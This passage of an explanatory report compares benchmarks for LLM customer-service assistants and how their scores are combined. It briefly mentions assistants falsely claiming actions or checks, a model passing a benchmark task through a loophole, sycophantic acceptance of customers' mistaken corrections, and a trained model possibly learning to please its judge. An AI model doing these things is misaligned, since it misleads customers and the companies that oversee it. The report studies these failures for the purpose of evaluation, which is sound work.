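| The customer lacks a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Average of the three procedures | 0.564 | 0.717 | 0.437 | 0.649 |

The dynamic design raised GPT-4o's average from 0.564 to 0.717. With it, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini also outscored GPT-4o with the static design. For both models, the advantage came entirely from conversations in which something went wrong, so a company that tested only conversations where everything worked would have seen almost no difference between the designs.

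In one exchange, a telecom customer did not have her customer ID and asked whether they could move on. The procedure required the assistant to stop there. The static GPT-4o gave the friendlier reply, "No problem at all!", and offered to check for outages or discuss upgrades. The dynamic GPT-4o-mini instead explained that it could not verify her account without the ID.

Part of the dynamic design's advantage is built in, because the control program follows the same graph that the benchmark uses for grading, and an assistant without the tools for later steps has little chance of skipping ahead. That is a sensible way to build a bank's assistant, but the score then measures the whole system and not just the model's ability to follow rules. The design also depends on an accurate graph, which Balaji and colleagues acknowledge is hard to draw where a procedure is poorly documented or often changes.

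The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may gain less from this help. The simulated customers also made mistakes, such as inventing a payment method or ending the conversation early, which may explain some of the low scores. Observe.AI reports that it uses the dynamic design for more than 6,000 calls a day. That shows the approach is practical, but it doesn't measure how often those calls follow the procedure.

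### Procedures taken from real calls

A procedure written for a benchmark may be tidier than the work people actually do. In October 2026 researchers at Dialpad, a business communications company, tried to avoid this by starting from records of about 350,000 real conversations. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, describe how they reduced these to 500 test scenarios:

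1. A language model listed the steps that human staff had taken in each conversation, and a program grouped similar sequences into 858 workflows.
2. A model wrote each workflow up as a "skill", meaning a set of instructions with permitted tools and limits. Automated checks reduced the 858 to 130, and human experts approved 80 of these.
3. A model generated 1,800 scenarios from the 80 skills, with simulated customers who might be efficient, vague or frustrated.
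4. The researchers kept 500 scenarios that GPT-5.5 had completed successfully, so at least one model could handle each of them.

In one skill, the assistant reschedules an installation visit. It must verify the caller's name before revealing the appointment and confirm the existing date before changing it. It must not promise an exact arrival time, because the company gives that by phone the afternoon before. It should ask for no more than two pieces of information at once. These rules are more specific than most benchmark policies and resemble the instructions a new employee might receive.

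A workflow drawn from past calls shows what staff did, which may differ from what the rules required. If an airline's staff often forgot the complaint notice, the workflow might leave it out too. Laskar and colleagues used an LLM judge to look for compliance errors such as missing identity checks, which would catch some of these gaps. A company could catch them more reliably by comparing each workflow with its rule cards.

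The study tested 17 models, each with the same simulated customer. A program first checked whether the assistant had used the required tools, recovered from any attempt to use an unavailable tool, and brought the conversation to an end. Five LLM judges then graded each conversation separately. To pass, a conversation had to meet all of these conditions:

- The assistant completed the task, or correctly transferred the customer or explained that the request was out of scope.
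- It scored at least 4 out of 5 for following the workflow.
- It scored at least 4 out of 5 for respecting the limits on its behaviour.
- It did not claim to have done something it had not done.
- It passed the program's checks.

The program's checks alone gave a far better impression than the full test:

| Model | Passed the program's checks | Passed the full test, average of five judges |
|---|---|---|
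| GPT-5.4 | 90.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.8% | 21.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 86.8% | 10.8% |

Ministral-8B passed the program's checks more often than Qwen3.5-9B, but every judge rated it lower on the full test. Using the required tools at some point in the conversation is evidently poor evidence that an assistant followed the workflow. The program did not check the order of the steps, though, so the results of a stricter program like CXBench's would probably have been closer to the judges' ratings.

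GPT-5.4 did best of the 17 models with all five judges, but its pass rate ranged from 33.8% with the strictest judge to 58.6% with the most lenient. It averaged 3.51 out of 5 for following the workflow and 4.68 for respecting limits, which suggests that it had more trouble completing required steps than avoiding forbidden ones. The second score is inflated, because judges were told to give a 5 whenever a scenario did not test a limit. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum where they could, so the models might do better with more reasoning.

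The judges also graded communication, meaning whether the assistant was concise, natural and not repetitive, but that score did not affect the verdict. An assistant could therefore pass while sounding abrupt to a grieving customer, and even a high communication score would not show that it had reassured her.

### When the policy has more than one reading

All these tests assume that the tester knows what the policy requires. Real policies often leave room for interpretation, so an assistant can fail a test for a defensible decision. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) mentions a τ²-bench airline task that Claude Opus 4.5 solved through a loophole, with a result that was valid under the policy but not what the designers had intended.

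Their benchmark, which appeared in May 2026, consists of cases with no single right answer. The researchers, some of whom work at Amazon, started with Amazon's public return policy. A language model picked out ambiguous clauses, and two people checked them. Some clauses use vague terms, such as "original or unused condition". Others omit the consequence of breaking a rule, such as the rule against combining items from different orders in one return.

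A language model wrote 500 return requests whose outcomes depended on these ambiguities, and the researchers narrowed them to 40. In one, the customer wants to return headphones she tested for two hours, a charger she used once and an unopened laptop cover. She has also received a warning about returning too many items. An assistant could refund everything because the items still look new, refund only the cover, or pass the case to a colleague because of the warning. Pairing each of the 40 requests with ten customer personalities gave 400 scenarios.

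The assistant must choose one of six decisions: a full refund, a partial refund, a gift card, a replacement, a refusal or a transfer to a human. A seventh result covers customers who give up. Borkakoty and colleagues count a request as ambiguous if at least two results are plausible. An LLM judge therefore scores from 1 to 5 how well the policy and the facts support the decision, instead of comparing it with an answer key. The judge separately grades the reasoning, the conversation and how well the result serves each side.

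This method can still separate good decisions from bad ones. Average scores for support for the final decision were 3.81 for GPT-4.1, 3.78 for GPT-5, 3.43 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2.70 for Qwen3.6-35B. But two assistants can both score well even if one grants a refund and the other refuses it, which the customers would consider unfair.

The four models often reached different results. All four agreed in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different result in 13.3%. In a smaller sample, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 agreed 21% of the time, compared with about 20% if both had chosen at random from the study's overall mix of results.

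The researchers chose the requests in a way that exaggerates the disagreement. They had a model answer 60 candidate requests three times each, kept all 35 that got varying answers, and added only five that got consistent ones. The results therefore show how models handle hard cases, but not how often such cases come up in an ordinary returns department.

Results also varied between runs of the same model. When the researchers ran the same scenarios three times, two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, compared with 34.2% for GPT-5 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of this variation came from the simulated customer, whose messages also changed from run to run. People also found the cases difficult. Annotators who judged ten of the requests marked between three and five results as plausible for each, and they disagreed about at least one result in nine of the ten.

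The assistant's tone also affected its decisions. In all four models, assistants with a "very helpful" personality refused fewer returns than those with a "direct" one. This is unsurprising, since the helpful personality's description allowed it to bend small rules. Still, a company that rewrites its assistant's instructions to make it kinder should repeat its policy tests. Customers' personalities had much smaller effects. Anxious and outgoing customers did slightly better, and agreeable ones slightly worse.

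Borkakoty and colleagues then added text to clarify the policy's ambiguous clauses. On a sample of 80 scenarios, this raised the average score for policy adherence by 0.26 points out of 5. It also worked better than ordering the assistant to reach a particular decision, because that decision sometimes contradicted the assistant's own reasoning. For a company, this suggests that some of the assistant's apparent failures are really faults in the policy, and that running the same case several times is an easy way to find them.

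Even when a refund decision is debatable, such as whether used headphones count as "unused", a tester can usually tell whether the assistant checked the customer's identity or gave a required notice. The tester can keep strict rule cards for those steps and accept several results for the refund itself.

A company can also require a transfer to staff when the policy does not settle a case. In DRIP-R, conversations that ended in a transfer had final policy-support scores at or near the highest for every model. The condition on such a card would be hard to check in ordinary conversations, because deciding whether a case is ambiguous takes judgement. The company could instead test it with cases that staff have already found ambiguous, and include some clear cases to check that the assistant does not transfer everyone.

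## Measuring how the customer was treated

In the invented refund case, reply B passes every check on facts, outcome and procedure, but gives a bereaved customer only two curt lines. To catch this, a tester needs a measure of reassurance that a grader can apply to a finished conversation. Researchers have tried labelling the techniques an assistant uses, scoring how fairly it handles a complaint, and checking whether it met a need the customer expressed.

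### Strategies from industry guidelines

Industry guidelines already tell staff how to talk to upset customers, so a tester could check whether an assistant follows them. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating, Synthesizing, and Enhancing for Customer Support Conversation*, built a framework for this from COPC, an international standard for managing customer service. It divides a conversation into five stages: making contact, identifying the problem and the customer's emotional state, exploring solutions, resolving the problem, and ending on good terms. The order can vary, and staff can show empathy even when they have no solution to offer.

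Each staff message gets one of twelve strategy labels. The table applies eleven of them to an invented conversation based on the refund case, leaving out "Others", which covers everything else. The last column shows how common each strategy is in the researchers' dataset, according to the conference version of the paper by Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026).

| What the assistant does | Strategy | Share of staff messages |
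|---|---|---|
| Greets the traveller | Greeting | 7.3% |
| Asks for her name and booking number | Identity Verification | 7.4% |
| Offers condolences on her father's death | Emotional Management | 11.9% |
| Repeats that she wants the bereavement fare for a trip she has taken | Restatement or Paraphrasing | 8.3% |
| Asks which flights she took | Problem Refinement | 6.6% |
| Explains that the fare does not apply after travel, and how to complain | Information Delivery | 14.9% |
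| Suggests what to include in a complaint | Providing Suggestions | 10.0% |
| Opens a complaint at her request | Resolution Implementation | 9.6% |
| Asks whether anything is still unclear | Feedback Request | 6.2% |
| Tells her where the airline will post updates | Relationship Continuation | 7.2% |
| Thanks her and ends the conversation | Appreciation and Closure | 8.4% |

These labels would show that reply B contains no Emotional Management, but they would not distinguish between the other three. A, C and D all offer condolences and then state a policy, so a grader would label them alike, even though A's policy is false and C leaves out the complaint route.

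Zhu and colleagues built their dataset from 690,000 transcribed customer service conversations in Chinese. They filtered out the weakest and had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite up to 500 on each topic so that staff used the strategies deliberately. After more filtering, experts certified in the COPC standard reviewed the rest, leaving 1,855 conversations. The share of staff messages that used one of the eleven named strategies rose from 55% before the rewriting to 98% afterwards, and the average conversation grew from 19 messages to 27.

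The dataset is therefore better evidence of what the guidelines recommend than of what comforts people. DeepSeek-R1 also rewrote the customers' messages, so when a customer sounds calmer after an apology, the model may have added the calmer tone.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether models could name the strategy behind the next staff message and write that message. GPT-4o named the right strategy 43% of the time when it read the reference conversation up to that point, and 36% when the conversation contained its own earlier replies. Always guessing Information Delivery would be right about 15% of the time. Several strategies are often reasonable at the same moment, so many of the answers marked wrong may have been good choices.

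Training helped the smaller models most. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 generate both sides of 11,232 new conversations and fine-tuned four models on them. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 42%, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B's rose from 37% to 43%. Since DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the training and the test conversations, some of the gain may come from the models learning patterns specific to DeepSeek-R1.

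Three professional annotators also rated 100 conversations from 1 to 5. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B averaged 3.79, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 3.55. This score combined empathy with accuracy, helpfulness and three other qualities, so it does not show which model was the most reassuring. The annotators did not rate the models before fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues state that they built the dataset to help train customer service staff, not to evaluate live chatbots, so a company that used it as a test would be going beyond its intended purpose.

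The older dataset of emotional-support conversations that inspired this framework has a separate label for "Affirmation and Reassurance", which *TransESC* (2023) defines as affirming a person's ideas, motivations and strengths. The customer service list of strategies has no such label, so when a bank employee tells a locked-out customer that the money is safe, the reply might count as Emotional Management or Information Delivery.

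The count also depends on how graders treat mixed messages. *Beyond Feeling Better* (2026) reports that 15.4% of supporters' messages in the older dataset were originally labelled as affirmation and reassurance. The study recoded 300 of the supporters' messages by the function of the main clause, with a rule that a sympathetic opening does not outweigh the practical help after it. Under this rule, "I'm so sorry, here is how to unlock your account" counts as problem solving, though a grader who looked for any sympathetic phrase would count it as comfort.

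### Scoring the fairness of a complaint

A complaint is a harder test of reassurance than an ordinary request, because the company has already let the customer down. In *ServiceBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, graders judge how fairly an assistant handles complaints. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from justice theory, which marketing researchers have used since the 1990s to explain why a refund alone may not satisfy a customer. People also care about how staff treat them and how the company reaches its decision.

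An LLM judge reads the finished conversation and gives three scores from 1 to 5:

| Score | What the judge looks for | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional justice (respect) | Specific attention to the customer's concern and feelings | Stock phrases, repeated questions, going in circles |
| Procedural justice (process) | A clear account of what the company knows, what is uncertain and what happens next | Vague promises to escalate or review the case |
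| Distributive justice (remedy) | An outcome in proportion to the harm and the company's responsibility | Too little for serious harm, or a breach of the rules on remedies |

The judge's instructions on respect include "Do not reward politeness, fluency, or generosity by themselves". This is stricter than a strategy label, since a standard condolence would earn the label but little credit for respect. An assistant can also refuse an unreasonable demand without losing marks on the remedy score, provided it explains the decision fairly.

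The 2,500 complaints cover airlines, hotels, restaurants, retail, and ride-hailing and delivery. Ng and colleagues began with public complaints to companies' accounts on X. These were usually too short to support a long conversation, so they used a language model to add a plausible sequence of events, the customer's expectations and a company record. They then selected and edited the final cases by hand.

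### How the customer reveals the story

In most of the complaints, the assistant has to find out what went wrong while it is trying to calm the customer down. *ServiceBench* gives the simulated customer a private account of the whole experience, averaging 291 words, and the assistant only a short summary and whatever the company has on record. The customer's opening message is at most 50 words long. After each reply, the customer decides what else to reveal:

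z_t = z_(t−1) ∪ δ_t

Here z_t is everything the customer has revealed by turn t, δ_t is what the customer adds in that turn, and ∪ combines the new facts with the old ones. What the customer adds depends on their personality and expectations, and on how the assistant has behaved so far. A "passive and cold" customer, for example, gives few details unless the assistant asks specific questions. The conversation ends when the customer accepts the response or gives up on it.

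The assistant can offer a refund, compensation for a loss, or a goodwill credit or voucher of up to $200 as an apology. Its instructions are to offer no more than the case justifies. The table shows five of the seven models, with each figure averaged across the five industries.

| Model | Respect | Process | Remedy | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.54 | 3.40 | 4.00 | 89% | $41 |
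| GPT-5 | 3.31 | 3.50 | 3.94 | 96% | $48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.94 | 2.93 | 3.43 | 89% | $58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 2.38 | 2.93 | 76% | $13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.24 | 2.19 | 2.87 | 57% | $39 |

All seven models scored higher for the remedy than for respect or process. Part of this gap may come from the scales, because a 4 for remedy may be easier to earn than a 4 for respect. The assistant's instructions also cover the rules on remedies in much more detail than how to treat people. Comparisons between models on the same scale are safer. Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro satisfied the same share of customers, but Qwen3-32B scored 0.6 lower for respect and spent about $17 more per complaint. Counting only accepted offers would have missed both differences.

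### Offering money before asking questions

Ng and colleagues measured coverage, the share of a case's relevant facts that the customer had revealed when each assistant first offered goodwill. If a case contains ten relevant facts and the customer has revealed two, coverage is 20%.

In 92% of cases, Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its first reply, when customers had revealed an average of 18.64% of the facts. GPT-4o mini did so in 63% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 31% and made its first offer in the second turn in another 48%. Coverage somewhat understates the information available to the assistants, because they also had the summary and the company record, but those documents could not show how the failure had affected the customer.

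One hotel complaint illustrates the problem. A guest's shower would not turn off, and she had to change rooms at 1 a.m. She asked what had happened and wrote that she did not want just an apology. DeepSeek-V4-Pro apologised, refunded the $169 night, added a $100 credit and asked how the disruption had affected her plans. She replied that she had started an early hike exhausted and still didn't understand why maintenance couldn't stop the shower. The assistant answered with details of the refund and said it was "glad we could make this right". She accepted, but added that she would have liked more explanation.

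Most models offered more money for more serious failures, so they could apparently tell how bad a complaint was. They had difficulty using the conversation to find out what the customer wanted. Asking more questions does not always help. When a customer's hotel booking vanished from a website, GPT-5 kept asking for details such as the room type and the number of clicks, long after he had explained the problem and asked for a clear answer.

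Scores were lowest for problems that needed investigation, such as baggage the airline had failed to trace, and highest where the next step was obvious, as with a faulty or dangerous product. When the researchers gave the assistants the customer's whole story at the start, all three scores rose and the replies showed more empathy. Knowing more about the case evidently improved how the assistants treated people as well as what they offered.

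### Written procedures and further training

*ServiceBench* tested four models with and without written procedures for handling complaints, which Ng and colleagues based on industry examples. The procedures made the models sound less formulaic, although a company might worry that they would do the reverse.

| Model | Respect | Process | Remedy | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.17 to 3.86 | 3.35 to 3.83 | 3.83 to 4.07 | $54 to $53 |
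| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.47 to 3.88 | 3.13 to 3.70 | 3.90 to 4.12 | $49 to $46 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.92 to 3.35 | 2.83 to 3.27 | 3.18 to 3.58 | $71 to $75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.20 to 2.71 | 2.30 to 2.65 | 2.72 to 3.16 | $11 to $20 |

GPT-5's score for respect rose by 0.69, more than its score for process did. Examples of past complaints helped less. Giving the models both the examples and the procedure worked worse than giving them the procedure alone in all four cases, perhaps because the models had trouble reconciling particular decisions with general instructions.

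These procedures were guides to handling complaints well. A legal notice of the kind that *CXBench* checks might affect tone differently, but *ServiceBench* doesn't test this. The researchers also didn't measure how closely the assistants followed the procedures, so the experiment shows that the instructions helped, but not that the assistants complied with them.

Further training had an even larger effect on a small model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers fine-tuned it on 5,125 good replies from earlier conversations. They then applied direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, using 1,018 pairs aimed at the weaknesses they had found.

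| Model | Respect | Process | Remedy | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 2.85 | 2.76 | 3.23 | $86 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.68 | $51 |
| After both kinds of training | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.60 | $45 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 3.11 | 3.37 | 3.84 | $58 |

The trained model came to score higher than GPT-5 on respect and process while giving away about half as much money as before. Its remedy score stayed below GPT-5's and fell slightly in the second round of training. The researchers tested the model on complaints it had not trained on, which makes the result more convincing. However, they had chosen the fine-tuning examples partly by their justice scores, so the model may also have learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

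*ServiceBench* does not include full company policy manuals, working backend systems or a comparison with human staff. When the assistant told the hotel guest that it had processed her refund, testers had no payment system to check. A company would have to add its own rules and records to tell whether a reassuring claim like this was true.

### Needs that the customer expresses

The same reply can suit one customer and annoy another, so a general standard of good treatment is hard to set. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the task the same, varies the customer, and grades the assistant on what that customer asked for. The benchmark, posted in autumn 2026, covers six fields, from health to travel.

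The customer service part has 132 cases, built from the guidelines in an existing dataset of service conversations. The assistant receives a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. In 71 cases it must approve or refuse a request by applying a rule, and in 34 it must pass the case to a manager. In 12, the customer misremembers a fact and the record contradicts them. Another 10 depend on an identity check, and in the last 5 the right action depends on whether the customer keeps insisting.

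Eight simulated customers each have a persona card, which describes how the customer behaves and usually one critical need. The assistant never sees the card and has to infer the need from the customer's messages. Every case runs once with each of these customers and three times with a neutral one who has no card. The eight persona conversations for a case start with the same question and first reply, so they differ only from the customer's second message onwards.

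A judge gives each need a credit of 1 if the assistant met it, 0.5 if it partly met it and 0 if it did not. The judge leaves out needs that the customer never mentioned or that the assistant had no chance to answer. The score is the average credit within each conversation, then averaged across conversations. Suppose a customer is frustrated by a refusal. Her critical need is to learn the reason and what she can do next, and a lesser need is to have her frustration acknowledged. An assistant that explains both the reason and the next steps but ignores her frustration gets credits of 1 and 0, so it scores 0.5 but still passes the separate check on critical needs.

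The table gives results from the paper's appendix, which covers the 14 models with full transcripts and comparable test settings. The last column shows the difference in task completion relative to the neutral customer, in percentage points.

| Customer | Critical need | Needs score | Change in completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustrated by a refusal | The reason and the next step | 87.9 | −0.5 |
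| Sensitive to risk | Side effects explained | 78.5 | −3.8 |
| Wants options | A choice of options | 77.9 | −1.8 |
| Wants the reason | The rule behind the outcome | 75.3 | −7.5 |
| Bundles questions | An answer to every question | 63.7 | −4.6 |
| Worried about money | The exact amount and timing | 62.0 | −0.7 |
| Doubts themselves | Facts checked against the record | 37.1 | +0.7 |
| Gives up early | None | None | −7.2 |

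The customer's behaviour affected how a conversation ended much more than it affected what the assistant decided. Customers who gave up early often left before the assistant had taken the callback number it needed to pass them to a manager. Customers who wanted a reason tended to stay too long, asking why the problem had occurred after the assistant had approved their request. Many assistants then passed them to a manager, although the policy called for closing the case. In one such case, only 3 of the benchmark's 20 models answered from the record and closed the case. The needs judge also gave lower scores to the models that handed the customer over, so both measures favoured a direct answer.

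For 9,683 conversations with the 14 models, Deng and colleagues could compare task completion with the customer's critical need.

| | Critical need met | Critical need not met |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 3,912 | 2,720 |
| Task not completed | 1,407 | 1,644 |

Assistants completed the task and fully met the customer's critical need in 40% of these conversations. When they completed the task, they left the need at least partly unmet 41% of the time. If the two had been unrelated, assistants would have done both about 38% of the time, close to the actual figure. A company that knows only that a task was completed therefore has little idea whether the customer got the help they asked for.

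The main results cover all 20 models, including several of the newest. Gemini 3.8 had the highest task score in customer service, 94.15, and a needs score of 77.25. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 led on needs with 79.44 and scored 87.74 on tasks. Grok 4.6 scored 83.68 on tasks but only 64.81 on needs. Even the best assistants thus have considerable room to improve on needs, and choosing by task score alone would miss some large differences in needs scores.

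### Why self-doubting customers fared worst

In those 20-model results, self-doubting customers had the highest average task score of any persona, 78.71, and the lowest needs score, 37.13. These customers state a fact and then doubt it, as when a shopper gives a purchase date and then wonders whether it was a week earlier. To meet their need, the assistant has to check the record and report what it shows.

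The policy often doesn't require this check. An assistant can accept the shopper's second date, handle the request correctly and earn full marks, even though the shopper still doesn't know which date was right. The shopper's doubt had little effect on task completion, which was only 0.7 points higher than with the neutral customer in the 14-model analysis.

In the same analysis, the policy forced a check in the 12 cases where the customer misremembered a fact, and assistants met the need in 108 of 126 scored conversations (86%). In the other 120 cases, they met it in 208 of 809 (26%). Deng and colleagues explain that in these cases the assistants accepted the customer's correction and moved on. This resembles, in milder form, the sycophancy that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm.

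The 60-point gap suggests that current assistants can check a worried customer's facts but mostly don't unless a rule tells them to. The two groups of cases also differ in other ways. When the customer has misremembered something, there is a definite error to find, and simulated customers voiced their doubt in 94% of those conversations, compared with 52% of the rest. The gap is too large to dismiss because of these differences.

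### Checking the facts or offering sympathy

The three methods would treat the replies in the refund case quite differently.

| Method | What counts as reassuring | Would it catch B's coldness? | Would it catch A's false promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy labels | A message that expresses understanding and care | Yes | No |
| Justice scores | Specific, attentive treatment that moves the complaint forward | Probably | Only if the case file includes the fare rule |
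| Expressed needs | A response to something the customer asked for | Only if she asked for acknowledgement | Not reliably, because the needs judge sees neither the policy nor the tool results |

Strategy labels give the most credit to sympathetic wording. *PersonaChatBench* gives it the least, because most of the needs it treats as critical are for information, and having frustration acknowledged is not one of them. This affects the result for self-doubting customers, because the benchmark defines their need as a check of the record, which kind wording alone could not meet. The low score here shows that assistants often failed to check the record, but not that real customers would have felt better if they had.

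*ServiceBench* offers some indirect support for checking. Its assistants scored higher for respect when they knew the whole story, and the guest with the broken shower still wanted an explanation after receiving an apology and $269. But a language model played that guest, and another model graded the conversation. None of these studies asked real customers how they felt after an apology alone, a check alone or both.

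Whether sympathy or information reassures a customer more probably depends on the worry. If a person locked out of a bank account is worried about their money, the assistant can settle the question by checking the balance and reporting that the money is there. Without that check, sympathy leaves the question open and "your money is safe" is a guess. A traveller whose father has died has no such question about the death, so the assistant can only comfort her about it by acknowledging it. If she is also unsure whether she has 90 days to claim, explaining the fare policy will help her more than a second condolence.

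A tester can grade the check and the reply separately. When a customer is worried about a fact, the trace should show that the assistant looked up the record before it answered, and the reply should tell the customer what the record showed. *PersonaChatBench*'s needs judge reads the conversation without the tool results, so it might give full credit to an assistant that wrote "I've checked, and you're right" without checking. An assistant that checked without saying so would be correct, but the customer couldn't know that.

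## How separate scores are combined into one verdict

An airline that tests its assistant on facts, tone and rules gets three scores for every conversation. To choose between two assistants, or to decide whether one is ready for customers, it usually has to combine the scores into a single number or a pass-or-fail verdict. Many ways of doing this allow offsetting, where a high score on one demand makes up for a low score on another. For example, a warm tone can offset some of the marks a reply loses for a false promise.

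Published benchmarks and training methods allow offsetting to very different degrees, and the choice can change which assistant comes out ahead.

### Adding up rubric points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how models reply in conversations about health. Like a customer-service reply, a good answer to a worried patient has to be both correct and well put. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria that include accuracy and communication.

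Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good reply does, and negative ones describe faults. An LLM judge decides which criteria apply to the reply. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the scoring method, which for one conversation with m criteria amounts to

score = (z_1 w_1 + ... + z_m w_m) / (sum of the positive w's).

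Here w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and z_j is 1 if the reply does what the criterion describes and 0 if not. Faults reduce the top of the fraction but not the bottom, so a bad enough reply scores below zero.

In an invented rubric for the refund case, for example, reply A is kind but makes a false promise, reply B is correct but cold, reply C leaves out the complaint route, and reply D meets all three demands.

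| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the fare does not apply after travel | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Explains how to complain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Acknowledges the father's death | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Promises a claim that the policy rules out | −8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score out of 17 | | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Without the last criterion, A would score 9/17, or 0.53. Negative points therefore help limit offsetting, but they have less effect in a long rubric. If the positive criteria total 60 points, a reply that meets them all but also gives dangerous advice worth −10 still scores 50/60, or 0.83.

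The result also depends on the weights. If the airline moved one point from the complaint route to the condolences, C would score 13/17 and overtake B at 12/17. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival medical benchmark, objects that people chose HealthBench's weights "without a transparent rationale". An airline could answer that objection by writing down why a missing notice loses more or fewer points than a missing condolence.

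Researchers also differ over what to do with negative scores. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* averages the scores from all conversations, then raises the average to zero if it is negative. The pseudocode in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging. Suppose a model scores −0.5 in one conversation and 0.7 in another. The first method gives 0.10 and the second gives 0.35, because the second counts the −0.5 as zero. The first is better for a company that wants one very harmful reply to count for more than one useless reply.

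OpenAI still uses HealthBench, which has a section in the company's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), but the benchmark may no longer tell strong models apart. *InclusionMed* (2026), an index of medical benchmarks, left HealthBench out in November because it did not separate eight test models well enough. The index instead uses HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases in which clinicians ask the questions. On that test, all ten of the index's leading models scored higher on communication with patients than on clinical decisions. A single total would hide that difference. An airline might likewise find that its assistant's condolences are better than its knowledge of the fare rules.

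### A weighted sum

A tester can also score each demand separately and then add the scores using fixed weights. *SAGE* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) does this for customer service, giving procedure a weight of 0.8 and the quality of the chat 0.2.

Like JourneyBench, SAGE turns each standard operating procedure into a graph. The correct route through it depends on the company's records and on a few facts about the conversation, such as what the customer wants and whether they are calm. For example, the telecom procedure covers customers under contract who ask to change package and would owe a penalty for doing so. The assistant should make the change if the customer is calm and pass the conversation to a human if they are discontented.

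A test runs as follows:

1. A simulated customer talks to the assistant. At each turn, the assistant writes a reply and also states how it classifies the conversation, which steps of the procedure it is following and what action it is taking.
2. Three LLM judges classify the same conversation, and the majority view counts as correct. They also grade the reply, and the test averages their grades.
3. A program called the rule engine combines the judges' classifications with the company's records and follows the graph to find the correct steps and action.

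The scores are then

procedure = 0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action

total = 0.8 × procedure + 0.2 × chat.

The path score is the number of correct steps the assistant listed, divided by the number of steps in the correct path. Extra steps don't lower the score, so an assistant that listed all seven stages of the telecom procedure would get 5/5 on the discontented customer's path, which uses only five of them. JourneyBench has the opposite fault, since it gives 0 to a conversation with even one unnecessary tool call.

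The action has little weight, at 0.2 of the procedure score and so only 0.16 of the total, which is less than the chat's share. In the scenario on refunds for online purchases, the 27 models averaged 88.0 for classification and 66.0 for path, but chose the right action only 29.5% of the time. The formula combines these figures into a respectable procedure score of about 67, even though the models usually chose the wrong action.

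Reassurance has even less weight. The judges grade the chat on accuracy, compliance, language, usefulness and a natural, empathetic manner. The last of these makes up a quarter of the chat score, or 5% of the total.

Shi, Gao and colleagues tested the models in six scenarios: online purchases, parcel delivery, telecom packages, property services, airline refunds and online education. The table shows the four models with the highest totals and two lower-ranked ones.

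| Model | Procedure | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.10 | 74.68 | 72.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.10 | 77.38 | 71.56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 71.27 | 71.89 | 71.40 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.08 | 68.11 | 71.29 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 66.59 | 75.29 | 68.33 |
| GLM-4.7 | 68.68 | 61.52 | 67.25 |

The last two rows show how a higher score on one measure can offset a lower score on another. GLM-4.7 scored 2.09 points higher than MiniMax-M2.1 on following procedures, which adds 1.67 points to its total. MiniMax-M2.1 scored 13.77 points higher on chat, which adds 2.75. MiniMax-M2.1 therefore finishes 1.08 points ahead, although procedure has four times the weight of chat. GLM-4.7 would rank above it only if the weight of procedure rose from 0.8 to at least 0.87. Offsetting also affects the top of the table, where DeepSeek-V3.2 almost matches the leader on procedure but comes fourth.

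Shi, Gao and colleagues defend this by suggesting that human-like conversation "can occasionally compensate for minor procedural deviations" in how users see the service. That is plausible for a small slip, but good chat adds the same amount to the total whether the slip was small or serious, and the study had no real customers who could confirm the suggestion.

The researchers also varied how difficult the simulated customers were. These are the averages for all the models:

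| Customers | Procedure | Chat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 69.2 | 63.1 | 68.0 |
| Mildly difficult | 67.0 | 63.0 | 66.2 |
| Hostile | 59.8 | 61.2 | 60.1 |

With hostile customers, the procedure score was 9.4 points lower than with cooperative ones, but the chat score was only 1.9 points lower. In parcel delivery, the procedure score fell from 84.0 to 54.5 while the chat score rose from 55.2 to 63.6. A company that looked only at the chat score would have concluded that the assistant handled hostile customers about as well as cooperative ones.

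The pattern did not hold in airline refunds and property services, where procedure scores rose with hostile customers. The hostile customers also brought different problems, such as emergencies, so harder requests may explain some of the overall drop. Still, the results are a good reason to publish the two scores next to the total, as SAGE does.

### A plain average

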